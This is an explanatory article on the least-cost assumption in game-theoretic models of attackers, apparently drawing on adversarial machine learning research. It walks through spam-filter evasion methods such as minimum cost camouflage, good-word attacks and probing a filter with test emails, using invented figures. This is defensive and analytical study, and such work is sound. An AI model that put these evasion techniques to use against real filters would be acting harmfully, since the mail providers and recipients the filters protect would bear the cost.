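# Do Attackers Choose the Least Costly Attack? The Cost Assumption in Game-Theoretic Models of Adversaries

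## Attackers, costs and games: the terms of the question

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose outcome depends on what somebody else chooses. Computer security researchers use it to model a contest between a defender, who decides what to let through, and an attacker, who wants to get something past the defender. Email spam is the usual example, with a spammer as the attacker and an email provider as the defender. The spammer sends an advertisement for pills to a million addresses and finds that the provider's filter has put it in the junk folder. The spammer then changes some of the wording and tries again. This change is a *transformation*, which turns the original email, x, into a new one, x′, that the filter lets through.

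Rewording an email takes time and perhaps money, and the new version may sell fewer pills if it can't name them. Modellers combine these into a *transformation cost*, written c(x, x′). Many then assume that the spammer picks the lowest-cost transformation that gets past the filter. This is the *least-cost assumption*. A defender who relies on it builds the filter for the attack that the model predicts, so if the prediction is wrong, the filter may be tuned to emails that spammers don't send.

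The idea entered machine learning through research on spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described a game between a classifier (a program that sorts items into classes, here spam and legitimate mail) and an adversary who incurs a cost for altering emails. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) examined how an attacker who can only send test emails might find a low-cost one that passes the filter. Around 2010, researchers studied "prediction games", in which filter and sender each have their own costs. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) gave conditions under which such a game has a single stable outcome, and *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) corrected a flaw in the proof. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015; in print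 2016) extended the approach beyond criminals. Its opening example is parents who might fill an attic with unread books because a school's admission formula counts the books at home. Its title is now the name for the study of classifiers whose subjects alter their features, at a cost, to obtain a better decision.

### What a transformation costs

The cost function c takes two emails, the original and the altered one, and returns a number. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) gives the usual minimum conditions: the number is never negative, and the cost is zero if the email is unchanged, so c(x, x) = 0. Modellers can otherwise define c as they like, and they have done so in quite different ways.

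Some cost functions are meant to measure what the attacker loses. When Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, they chose costs that roughly reflect lost revenue. A spammer who removes a malware link from a message loses a lot, because the message then has no purpose. In a worked example in *Adversarial Data Mining*, Kantarcioglu and Xi give a disguised attack a profit of 1, minus a penalty for each unit of change, with a minimum of 0. If the penalty is 0.45 per unit, an attack changed by two units earns a profit of 0.1.

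Others measure how much the email has changed. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) defines the cost as half the average squared distance between the old and new emails, measured on the features the filter uses, such as which words occur. Doubling the distance quadruples the cost. According to *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), strategic classification usually uses the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales features according to how much they vary and how they vary together.

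A spammer could in principle calculate lost revenue from their accounts. A distance is a proxy for that loss, and it is attractive because the defender can compute it without knowing anything about the spammer's business.

### What the attacker is after

Write f(x′) for the filter's verdict on the altered email. An attacker who fits the least-cost assumption solves this problem:

> choose x′ to minimise c(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = pass

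The survey *Security Matters* (2018) uses the term "least-cost attacks" for attacks that succeed at the lowest possible cost to the attacker. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) adds a limit on the cost the attacker will tolerate. If even the least costly email that would get past the classifier exceeds that limit, the attacker sends the original unchanged.

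A *utility-maximising attacker* cares about profit:

> choose x′ to maximise G(x′) − c(x, x′)

G(x′) is the expected gain from sending x′. The formula doesn't require the attacker to choose the least costly attack. A spammer will spend another dollar on rewording whenever it brings in more than a dollar. How costly an attack can be and still be worthwhile depends on G. Hardt and colleagues let the gain depend only on the verdict, with acceptance worth +1 and rejection −1, so switching from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 and nobody makes a change that costs 2 or more. Li and Vorobeychik also study an attacker who gains from looking more innocent than the filter requires and will accept some extra cost to do so.

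A *budget-bounded attacker* wants to do harm and has a fixed amount to spend:

> choose x′ to maximise D(x′), subject to c(x, x′) ≤ B

D(x′) is the damage to the defender and B is the limit. Below the limit, this attacker does not prefer a less costly attack to a more costly one. Kantarcioglu and Xi use this kind of model to build classifiers meant to withstand attack. They leave out the attacker's own utility, cap what the attacker can do, and assume that the attacker gains as the defender loses.

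The same split appears in research on image classifiers, where an attacker adds faint noise to a picture so that a program mislabels it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) sorts such attacks into "minimum-norm" attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error, and "fixed-budget" attacks, which do as much damage as they can within a set limit on the size of the change. "Cost" here means only the size of the change, not money or effort, and "damage" often means how confidently the program gives the wrong answer.

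These objectives can lead to different choices of attack. Suppose the spammer has a budget of 10 and three rewordings, all of which pass the one filter the spammer can test. The figures are invented, and money is in hundreds of dollars.

| Rewording | Cost | Expected gain | Gain minus cost | Spam delivered (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspell the product's name | 1 | 4 | 3 | 40 |
| Rewrite the pitch in ordinary prose | 3 | 9 | 6 | 80 |
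| Write a separate text for each group of recipients | 8 | 10 | 2 | 95 |

A least-cost attacker misspells the name, a utility-maximising attacker rewrites the pitch, and a budget-bounded attacker who measures damage by the amount of spam delivered writes the separate texts.

The misspelled email would deliver much less because it passes the filter only narrowly, and other providers run different filters. Research on classifiers describes a similar effect. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) contrasts minimum-distance attacks with maximum-confidence ones, which go as deep into the "legitimate" region as the budget allows. Maximum-confidence attacks need more modification, but they tend to work better against a classifier other than the one the attacker practised on. *AttackBench* (2024) describes the trade-off between achieving high confidence and keeping the change small.

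The minimum-norm and fixed-budget approaches are closely related if all that matters is whether an item gets through. *AttackBench* points out that the median size of the smallest successful change is also the budget at which half the attacks succeed. The two approaches diverge when a larger change gives the attacker some benefit beyond getting the item through.

### Who moves first

A player's *best response* is the choice that gives them the highest payoff, given what the other player does. For a spammer facing a particular filter, it is whichever x′ solves the spammer's version of the problem above. The spammer has to know the filter to work this out, and *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) notes that the strategic classification literature has generally assumed that people know the classifier exactly. In the paper's own model, they estimate the classifier from examples.

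A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, so each strategy is a best response to the other. Suppose the filter blocks the word "pills" and the spammer writes "p1lls". This pair isn't an equilibrium if the provider would do better by blocking "p1lls" as well. The concept suits games in which each side acts without seeing the other's move. Even in such games, as Brückner and colleagues explain, a prediction game may have no equilibrium or several, and if the two players choose strategies from different equilibria, both may do arbitrarily badly.

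In a *Stackelberg game* one player commits first and the other responds after seeing the commitment. With spam, the email provider installs a filter, and the spammer probes it with test emails before rewording. The provider works backwards to solve the game. It finds the spammer's best response to every filter it could install, then picks the filter that does best against the response it would draw. Brückner and Scheffer chose this form for spam because senders learn from experience and experiments with the filter. The choice is somewhat pessimistic. Brückner and colleagues observe that email providers don't publish full documentation of their security measures, so a real spammer knows less than the model assumes.

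Researchers disagree about who should move first. Kantarcioglu and Xi have the attacker go first and the defender retrain the classifier afterwards, which fits a provider that updates its filter after each new wave of spam. Brückner and Scheffer think this order contradicts the intuition behind the problem, because a defender who already knows how the attacker will transform the data has only an ordinary optimisation problem to solve. Sometimes the order makes little difference to the defender. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that, in a class of games drawn from real security work and under one restriction, any optimal strategy for a defender who commits first is also a Nash equilibrium strategy.

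In a Stackelberg game with the defender as leader, the defender uses the attacker's cost function to choose its own strategy. The provider can't work backwards from the spammer's best response without estimating what each rewording costs the spammer.

### Convexity

Much of the mathematics depends on the shape of the cost. A cost is *convex* if its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points, so each further unit of change costs at least as much as the last. Here are two invented price lists for changing up to four words. On the first, the spammer starts with harmless synonyms and then has to make increasingly damaging substitutions. On the second, the spammer buys a rewriting program for 10 and then pays 1 per word.

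| Words changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by hand: total cost | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Rewriting by hand: cost of the latest word | – | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Buying the program: total cost | 0 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Buying the program: cost of the latest word | – | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A cost is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph between them. For rewriting by hand, the line from zero words to four is at 8 for two words, above the true cost of 4. The same holds for any other pair of points, so this cost is convex. With the program, the line is at 7 for two words, below the true cost of 12, so that cost isn't convex. A cost that rises by the same amount with each word still counts as convex, because its graph coincides with the line.

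Convexity makes a cost easier to minimise. The graph has a single valley, so if no small step lowers the cost, no large step will either. For this to hold, the set of emails that pass must have no gaps or dents. If the curve also bends upwards everywhere (strict convexity), there is at most one lowest-cost point.

The same shape makes a payoff harder to *maximise*. A convex payoff has increasing returns, meaning that each further unit of change brings in at least as much as the last. If changing n words earns the spammer n² and costs 3 per word, the net result for zero to four words is 0, −2, −2, 0 and 4. A spammer who tries changing one word loses money and may well give up, although changing four would have made a profit. If instead each word earns 4 and the total cost is n², the net results are 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0. The spammer can then find the best result by changing one word at a time and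 stopping at two. It is therefore worth checking whether "convex" describes the attacker's cost or payoff.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Do attackers minimise cost at all, and do the cost functions in models resemble attackers' real costs? The answer to either question can be yes while the answer to the other is no.

Imagine a spammer who always sends the least costly email that gets past the filter, and a modeller who measures cost by counting changes to a list of the words present. Replacing "cheap" with "affordable" counts as two changes, because one word disappears and another appears. Replacing the product's name with "hello" also counts as two, but no seller would consider the two replacements equally costly. Li and Vorobeychik designed a cost function that accounts for synonyms because simple distance measures miss this difference. In this example, the spammer fits the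 least-cost assumption, but the modeller still predicts the wrong email because the costs are mismeasured. In the opposite case, the modeller measures every cost correctly, but the spammer knowingly chooses a more costly email because it sells more pills.

The two failures can look identical. Suppose a researcher finds a spam email with twelve altered words where three would have got it through the filter. Perhaps the spammer wasn't minimising cost, or perhaps a program made the alterations and twelve cost no more than three. The researcher can't tell which from the email alone. Hardt and colleagues concede that a model of cost "can never be perfectly realistic", and they tested their filter on the assumption that their own cost function was only roughly correct. That is a sensible precaution for a defender, but it doesn't measure spammers' actual costs. An experimenter who sets the cost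 of every change can find out whether people minimise cost, but learns nothing about costs outside the laboratory. Somebody who studies real spam sees what attackers did and has to work out their costs from other evidence.

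## The argument that attackers choose the cheapest change that works

A spammer who cares only about profit may still end up choosing the cheapest rewording that passes the filter. Suppose a delivered email is worth g to the spammer, whatever its wording, and a blocked one is worth nothing. The profit from sending x′ is then:

> g − c(x, x′) if x′ passes
>
> −c(x, x′) if x′ is blocked

Changing an email that the filter will block anyway only adds cost, so the spammer does best to leave a blocked email alone and make nothing. Every email that passes earns the same g, so the most profitable is the one with the lowest cost, c\*. The spammer makes the change if c\* is below g and otherwise sends the original.

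Suppose three rewordings pass and cost 2, 4 and 7. If the gain g is 5, their profits are 3, 1 and −2, and if g is 50, they are 48, 46 and 43. The larger gain makes all three worth sending, but the cheapest still brings the most profit.

*Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024) derives the rule this way, with the same gain of 2 from acceptance that Hardt and colleagues use. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) has the same rule with a gain of 1, in a model where the classifier can also abstain. Papers differ on what happens when the cost exactly equals the gain, but this makes little difference.

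*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) works out what the rule predicts when a classifier accepts everyone whose score reaches a threshold. Suppose the passing score is 70, each extra point has a cost, and passing is worth the cost of at most 15 points. Everyone between 55 and 70 then moves up to exactly 70, because going higher would add cost without any benefit. People below 55 stay where they are because passing would cost them too much, and people already at 70 or above have no reason to move.

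Some models work without assuming that people choose the cheapest change. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), a graph links each set of features to the sets a person could change it to. The person moves to any reachable set that the classifier accepts, and the model doesn't rank the possible changes by cost.

Where costs do vary, the derivation relies on four conditions:

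1. Every email that passes is worth the same. This is why g drops out of the comparison. If some wordings sell more pills than others, the spammer has to weigh sales against cost.
2. The spammer knows exactly which emails pass. Otherwise the expected gain from a rewording is g multiplied by its chance of passing, and a more expensive rewording may have a better chance.
3. The game lasts one round. The spammer ignores any effect that today's email has on the filter the provider installs next month.
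4. Searching is free. The cost c(x, x′) covers making the change but not the work of discovering that it is the cheapest one.

*Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) describes this kind of best response as the typical model of strategic behaviour, and an idealised one.

### The minimum cost camouflage

Dalvi and colleagues worked out the rule in full for a naive Bayes filter, the standard kind of spam filter in 2004. Such a filter gives each word points for how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate email. (The points are the logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies.) It adds up the points as if the words occurred independently, hence "naive", and blocks the email if the total is above a threshold. An email's *gap* is the amount by which its total exceeds the threshold.

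In their model each word has its own price for being changed, and the cost of altering an email is the sum of these prices. The spammer's problem is then:

> choose a set of changes to minimise their total cost, subject to: points removed from the score ≥ gap

The attacker either makes each change or doesn't, and can give each word only one new value. This makes the problem an *integer linear program*, in which the totals are simple sums and the choices are whole numbers. Dalvi and colleagues call the email given by the solution the *minimum cost camouflage* of the original.

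Here is an invented example, for an email with a gap of 6.

| Change | Points off the score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add the word "meeting" | 4 | 2 |
| Misspell the product's name | 6 | 4 |
| Replace "free" with "complimentary" | 3 | 3 |

Adding "meeting" removes the most points per unit of cost, but it isn't enough by itself. If the spammer also replaces "free", the total cost is 5. Misspelling the product's name is enough by itself and has a cost of 4, so it is the minimum cost camouflage. A spammer who started by adding "meeting" would have missed it.

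With three possible changes, the spammer can check every combination, but each further option doubles the number of combinations. Dalvi and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard, because the *knapsack problem*, finding the most valuable set of items that will fit in a bag, is a special case of it. No known method solves every large case of such problems quickly.

They avoid this by rounding the points to whole numbers and using *dynamic programming*, which builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. The algorithm computes the cheapest way to remove w points using only the first i words, for each w and i it needs. In the example, if the spammer skips the third change, the first two must remove all 6 points, which costs 4. If the spammer makes the third change at a cost of 3, the first two need to remove only 3 points, which costs 2 and brings the total to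 5, so skipping it is cheaper. The running time grows with the size of the gap and the number of possible word changes, not with the number of combinations. Finer rounding gives a more accurate answer but takes longer.

The spammer then uses the camouflage only if it costs less than the gain from getting through. If the gain is 5, the spammer misspells the name. If it is 3, the spammer sends the email unchanged and the filter blocks it. Sometimes a rough calculation is enough to rule out camouflage. The most efficient change in the table removes 2 points per unit of cost, so closing a gap of 6 points must cost at least 3, and a spammer who stands to gain less than that can stop searching.

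### Working backwards from the email that arrives

A provider who assumes that spammers follow this rule can build a better filter. For each incoming email x′, the provider needs to know how likely a spam email is to look like x′ after any changes the spammer makes. Dalvi and colleagues calculate this by adding up the probabilities of the original spam emails whose minimum cost camouflage is x′. They include x′ itself only if a spammer would have sent it unaltered, either because the ordinary filter would pass it or because no camouflage would be worth the cost.

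This can make an innocent-looking email more suspicious, since it may be disguised spam. It can also clear an email that looks like blatant spam. If a spammer could have profitably disguised that email, no spammer in the model would have sent it undisguised, so it must be legitimate.

Checking every possible original would take far too long, but the least-cost rule again narrows the search. Every change in a minimum cost camouflage must be necessary, because a spammer who could undo one and still get through would have left that change out. The provider therefore has to consider only those words in x′ whose reversal would push the email back over the threshold.

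Dalvi and colleagues also prove that if x′ is the cheapest camouflage for some original email, it is also the cheapest for every partly altered version in between. So if x′ isn't the cheapest camouflage for the email you get by undoing one change, the provider can rule out every original that would need that change to become x′. The proof assumes that changing a word directly never costs more than changing it by way of a third word. In their experiments, considering only originals one change away from x′ worked well.

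All this depends on the spammer making no unnecessary changes. Suppose the spammer adds one more innocent word than needed, so that the email would still pass if any one of the changes were undone. The provider then finds no candidate originals, and the adjusted filter treats the email as the ordinary filter would.

### The Ling-Spam experiment

Dalvi and colleagues tested the adjusted filter on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages the list received. The simulated spammer earned 20 for each spam email that got through. In the simplest version, the spammer could only add words, at a cost of 1 each. In the second, added words cost 0.1 per character. In the third, the spammer could replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words, at a cost of 1 per replacement.

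The provider gained 1 for each correct verdict, lost 1 for each spam email it missed, and lost more for each legitimate email it blocked. These are the results with that larger loss set at 10.

| Attack | Filter | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate emails blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 94 | 2 |
| Adding words, cost per word | Ordinary | 481 | 2 |
| Adding words, cost per word | Adjusted | 93 | 0 |
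| Adding words, cost per character | Ordinary | 477 | 2 |
| Adding words, cost per character | Adjusted | 94 | 0 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | Ordinary | 408 | 2 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | Adjusted | 164 | 1 |

When words cost 1 each, all 481 spam emails got past the ordinary filter. Of these, 94 would have passed unaltered, and the spammer could disguise each of the other 387 at a low enough cost to be worthwhile. The adjusted filter missed 93, one fewer than the ordinary filter had missed with no attack. It also stopped blocking legitimate emails, which Dalvi and colleagues attribute to their spammer rarely sending spam unaltered. The pattern was the same with penalties of 100 and 1,000. Against synonyms, the adjusted filter recovered much but not all of the loss.

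The recovery from 481 to 93 is impressive, but no spammers took part in the experiment. Dalvi and colleagues altered the test emails with the same algorithm that their adjusted filter assumes spammers use. The experiment shows that a provider can undo the damage done by a least-cost attacker whose costs are known, but no result could have shown whether real attackers minimise cost.

Dalvi and colleagues decided against solving the game for a Nash equilibrium, partly because the calculation is generally intractable and partly because an equilibrium assumes that the opponent plays optimally, which they called "highly unrealistic in our case". The spammer in their model still plays optimally against the ordinary filter, but they expected real adversaries to act suboptimally quite often and listed this as a problem for future work. They also thought each side was unlikely to know the other's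 costs, though they considered a rough guess plausible.

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), object that the spammer in this model knows everything about the ordinary filter and responds optimally to it, but has no idea that the provider has adjusted it. Li and Vorobeychik make a related complaint that some of the few early methods for filters with yes-or-no features assume an attacker who doesn't respond optimally.

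Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*, kept the profit-seeking spammer but dropped the assumption that the provider knows the spammer's costs, gains and beliefs. Their provider has a range of possible values for each, simulates many possible spammers, and counts how often each alteration is the spammer's best. They tested this on 4,601 emails with a spammer who could add at most one word. When the spammer's beliefs about getting caught were close to what the provider assumed, this filter and one built on fixed values performed about equally well. When the beliefs were further off, the fixed-value filter did worse, while the new filter's accuracy stayed above 87% in every setting they tested. The attackers were again simulated, so this is evidence about how to build a filter, not about how spammers behave.

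### What happened over repeated rounds

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the word-adding game over repeated rounds. In each round, the spammer trained a new naive Bayes model on the verdicts of the provider's latest filter and found the least costly camouflage against that model. The provider then adjusted the filter again.

The provider's average payoff kept alternating between two values because the spammer kept switching words. The spammer added the words that looked most innocent, then dropped them once they had turned up in so much spam that they no longer looked innocent. A round later they looked innocent again, and the spammer went back to them. The adjusted filter still did better than the ordinary one in every round.

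A spammer who minimises cost in each round therefore makes the most useful words less effective by using them. The single-round derivation does not include this loss in the cost.

### Finding a cheap disguise without seeing the filter

Lowd and Meek considered a spammer who can't look inside the filter. The spammer has one email that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can send test emails to an account behind the filter to see which get through. The spammer's ideal email is the one with the best sales pitch. Lowd and Meek assign a cost to every departure from it, and this cost includes lost effectiveness.

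They define the *minimal adversarial cost* of a filter as the lowest cost among all the emails it passes. *Adversarial classifier reverse engineering*, or ACRE, is the task of finding an email at that cost by sending test emails. A type of filter is "ACRE learnable" if some method always succeeds with a number of tests that is polynomial in the size of the problem, which rules out trying every combination of words. A spammer who can't find the exact minimum may settle for an email that costs at most k times as much. If some method can always find one within the same limit on tests, the type of filter is "ACRE k-learnable".

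A low-cost disguise can be hard to find. Lowd and Meek imagine a filter that passes only two emails, one of which the spammer already has. If the other has a lower cost, the spammer can find it only by luck or by trying an enormous number of emails.

Linear filters, which add up points as naive Bayes does, are much easier to beat. If the features are quantities the attacker can vary freely, the least costly attack changes only the feature that moves the score furthest per unit of cost. The attacker can measure how each feature affects the classification by trial and error, and can get as close to the minimum cost as desired.

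Words are harder, because a word is either in the email or not and the spammer can't push a single one any further. Lowd and Meek prove that even finding out which words affect the verdict can be intractable. But the spammer doesn't need to know this. If every change costs the same, the spammer can start from the email that already passes and repeat two steps:

- undo any change from the ideal email that turns out to be unnecessary
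- replace any two changes with a single new one, if the email still passes

When neither step is possible, the disguise uses at most twice the minimum number of changes. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, at least one of its changes would have more effect than some two of the current ones combined, so the spammer could still replace those two with that one.

Lowd and Meek tried a faster version of this procedure on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up points for words but sets them to separate the two classes as well as possible. Each added or disguised word had a cost of 1. The spammer chose from a dictionary of 23,000 words, the 1,000 most common words, or 1,000 random words, and Lowd and Meek ran each combination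 1,000 times. The table gives medians.

| Word list | Filter | Words changed | Cost relative to the minimum | Test emails sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| Dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| Common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| Common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |
| Random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 |
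| Random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 |

The worst result cost 1.5 times the minimum, well within the guarantee of 2. These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and the 27.6% of runs against maximum entropy in which the search never started. Lowd and Meek thought a spammer could usually fix this by starting from a different pair of emails.

### Cost as a measure of how hard a filter is to evade

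In these results the spammer had to change more than twice as many words to get past naive Bayes as to get past maximum entropy. An ordinary accuracy test would have favoured maximum entropy, which missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in Lowd and Meek's good-word study when nobody was attacking. Maximum entropy gives some words very large weights, so a spammer who finds those words needs only a few of them.

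Lowd and Meek use the minimum cost differently from Dalvi and colleagues, who needed the least-cost assumption to predict which altered emails would arrive. Lowd and Meek compare filters by the lowest cost at which an attacker can get through, called the minimal adversarial cost. A spammer may choose a costlier email, either needlessly or because it is a better one, but can't get through for less than that minimum. The comparison therefore holds even if no real spammer minimises cost, provided that the cost function is right. In this experiment the cost was the number of words changed, which may not match a spammer's real costs.

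In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) say they study the best possible attack to understand a classifier's weaknesses rather than to design real attacks. They also extend the approach to a much wider family of classifiers.

The number of test emails measures a second kind of difficulty that the minimal adversarial cost leaves out. The good-word study shows how the two trade off for a spammer who wants a list of words that will get half of the currently blocked spam past the filter.

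| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes: words needed | Naive Bayes: test emails | Maximum entropy: words needed | Maximum entropy: test emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess from public texts, with no testing | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Test until enough helpful words turn up | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Test until the most helpful words turn up | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Going from 59 words to 29 against naive Bayes takes almost 59,000 more test emails. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the spammer's business. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test emails reasonable if they get 10 million spam emails through, but if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, they think even 10,000 might be too many.

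## When a rational attacker pays more than the minimum

A profit-seeking attacker is sure to choose the least costly attack only if every attack that gets past the defence is worth the same, the attacker knows the defence, the game lasts one round and searching for attacks costs nothing. If any of these conditions fails, a rational attacker may choose a more costly attack.

### Attacks of unequal value

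Suppose two rewordings of a spam email both pass the filter. Rewording A costs 4 and brings in 12, and rewording B costs 6 and brings in 20. The profits are 8 and 14, so the spammer should send B, although A is cheaper.

Higher stakes make the least-cost rule worse here. If both gains double, to 24 and 40, the profits are 20 and 34, and B's lead grows from 6 to 14. But when every passing email is worth the same, a larger gain doesn't affect which email is best.

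*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) gives an example from payment fraud. A fraud detector uses a transaction's amount and the device that sent it. A fraudster who raises the amount from $200 to $2,000 has made a large change by any measure of distance, but if the transaction still gets through, it could be far more profitable. A model in which attackers always make the smallest change that succeeds would miss this attack.

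### An uncertain boundary

Now suppose every successful attack is worth 20 and each unit of change costs 1, but the attacker doesn't know how much change is needed to get past the defence. It could be anything from 0 to 8 units, all equally likely.

| Units bought | Chance of passing | Expected gain | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 50% | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 75% | 15 | 9 |
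| 8 | 100% | 20 | 12 |
| 10 | 100% | 20 | 10 |

The average requirement is 4 units, but an attacker who buys 4 fails half the time and makes only 6 on average, while one who buys 8 makes 12. On average, half of those 8 units are unnecessary, so someone who examined the attack afterwards and knew the defence might conclude that the attacker had been careless.

A further unit is worth buying if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points, because 5% of 20 is 1. In the table, every unit up to the eighth raises it by 12.5 points. But certainty is not always worth buying. If the requirement is between 0 and 8 in nine cases out of ten, and otherwise between 8 and 40, each unit after the eighth adds only about 0.3 points, so the attacker stops at 8 and accepts a 10% chance of failure.

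The attacker might also try to find out the requirement first. In the table's example, an attacker who knew it would buy exactly that amount, spend 4 on average and make 16, so the information is worth at most 4. If the test emails needed to get it cost more than that, overshooting is cheaper.

This is one reason to prefer maximum-confidence attacks to minimum-distance ones, which stop as soon as they cross the boundary. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) say the "main misconception" about such attacks is that they should involve as little change as possible. They trace the idea to research on image classifiers, where researchers looked for the smallest changes that caused an error to understand how sensitive neural networks are. An attacker has a different purpose, and one who has practised on a substitute classifier needs some margin for error.

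Biggio and Roli also note that Carlini and Wagner broke several defences against minimally changed images by using high-confidence attacks instead. Their result is a good reason to test defences against high-confidence attacks, but it is not evidence about what attackers prefer. A maximum-confidence attacker treats change as free up to the limit, which is also unrealistic if change costs money. In the example above, such an attacker with a budget of 10 would spend all of it, whereas the profit-maximising attacker stops at 8.

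Biggio and Roli are also sceptical of game-theoretic models. They say real attackers may not have the objectives the games assign them, and suggest checking the models against observed attacks.

### Trading a larger gain against the risk of detection

In the examples so far the defence stays put. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, analyse a game in which the attacker and the defender choose at the same time and the attacker weighs a larger reward against a higher risk of detection. The defender sees how a user behaves and decides whether to flag them as an attacker. The attacker's payoff from behaviour v is:

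> R(v) if the defender doesn't flag v
>
> R(v) − L if the defender flags v

R(v) is the immediate reward, which the attacker keeps whether or not the attack is detected. L is the loss from detection, which Dritsoula and colleagues interpret as the profit the attacker could have made from later attacks. The one-round game therefore includes the value of future attacks. It has no separate transformation cost, but the attacker gives up some immediate reward to lower the risk of detection.

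The defender's payoff is:

> −(attacker's payoff) − F × (1 − p)/p × (share of ordinary users flagged)

Here p is the probability that a user is an attacker, and F is the cost of a false alarm.

The defender could flag any combination of behaviours, but Dritsoula and colleagues prove that it loses nothing by using only threshold rules, which flag every behaviour that would earn an attacker at least some amount t. A fixed threshold usually isn't stable, because the attacker would stay just below it and the defender would then want to lower it, so in equilibrium the defender picks the threshold at random.

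Number the possible rewards from smallest to largest, r₁, r₂ and so on. Within the range that the defender uses, the probability of setting the threshold at rᵢ is:

> (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) / L

An attacker who moves up from rᵢ₋₁ to rᵢ gains the difference between them, but the chance of detection rises by that difference divided by L. Since a detected attacker loses L, the added expected loss equals the extra reward, and the attacker is indifferent between rᵢ₋₁ and rᵢ.

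The attacker randomises too. Except at the ends of the range, the probability of choosing reward rᵢ is:

> (1 − p)/p × F/L × (share of ordinary users whose behaviour has reward rᵢ)

The attacker thus imitates only the ordinary users whose behaviour would be most rewarding for an attacker. At these frequencies, the defender's gain from catching attackers at each reward level equals its loss from false alarms, so the defender has no reason to change the rule either.

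In the paper's numerical example, a user can access a target up to 100 times, and each access is worth 1 to an attacker. Ordinary users average 20 accesses. One user in five is an attacker, L is 120 and F is 140. With these figures, the formulas imply that the attacker never makes fewer than 23 accesses. Making exactly 23 is safe and earns 23. Each further access adds 1 to the reward and 1/120 to the chance of losing 120, so every number from 23 to 100 has an expected payoff of 23. The attacker makes 23 accesses about 12% of the time and 24 about 27% of the time, and rarely makes many more.

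The closest equivalent of a least-cost attacker in this game would cut back from 100 accesses only as far as necessary to be safe, and so would always choose 23. But if attackers did that, the defender would start flagging users with 23 accesses. The attacker therefore has to be somewhat unpredictable, which means taking risks most of the time.

Dritsoula and colleagues say the model doesn't fit filtered spam, because a spammer earns nothing from an email that nobody sees. They think it suits fake news and malicious phone apps, which can make money before anyone removes them. The model also makes the strong assumption that both sides know all the payoffs and how ordinary users behave.

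### Setup and running costs

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, divide the attacker's costs differently. In their "Advanced Adversarial Classification Game", the attacker's utility is the total reward minus an initial cost and an ongoing cost. The initial cost, I, covers such things as researching the target and training a substitute classifier to practise on. The ongoing cost, O, arises for every item attacked and includes computing time and any fee for using the defender's classifier. If an attack succeeds with probability s, the expected payoff per item is:

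> s × R₊ − (1 − s) × R₋ − O

R₊ is the reward for success and R₋ is the penalty for failure, which could arise because a failed attack helps the defender recognise the next one. The attacker's total utility is the payoff per item multiplied by the number of items, minus I.

An attack with a higher ongoing cost can be the better choice. Suppose success is worth 20 and failure has no penalty. One method costs 1 per item and succeeds 30% of the time, for an expected payoff of 5. Another costs 4 per item and succeeds 80% of the time, for an expected payoff of 12.

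The initial cost can reverse this. The second method earns 7 more per item, so if it also costs 700 to prepare and the first costs nothing to prepare, the second is better only for attackers with more than 100 items. An attacker with fifty emails and one with a million may choose different methods, even if they face the same filter and the same prices. Samsinger and colleagues don't analyse this choice, because they assume that all attacks have the same initial cost and that the attacker pays it even if they decide not to attack. Under these assumptions, the initial cost doesn't affect what the attacker does.

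They concentrate on a simpler decision, whether to attack at all. It is worthwhile if:

> s > (O + R₋) / (R₊ + R₋)

For the first method above, the right-hand side is 1/20, so any success rate above 5% would be enough. Samsinger and colleagues think penalties and ongoing costs are usually small compared with the reward. If so, a rational attacker will attack even with a slim chance of success.

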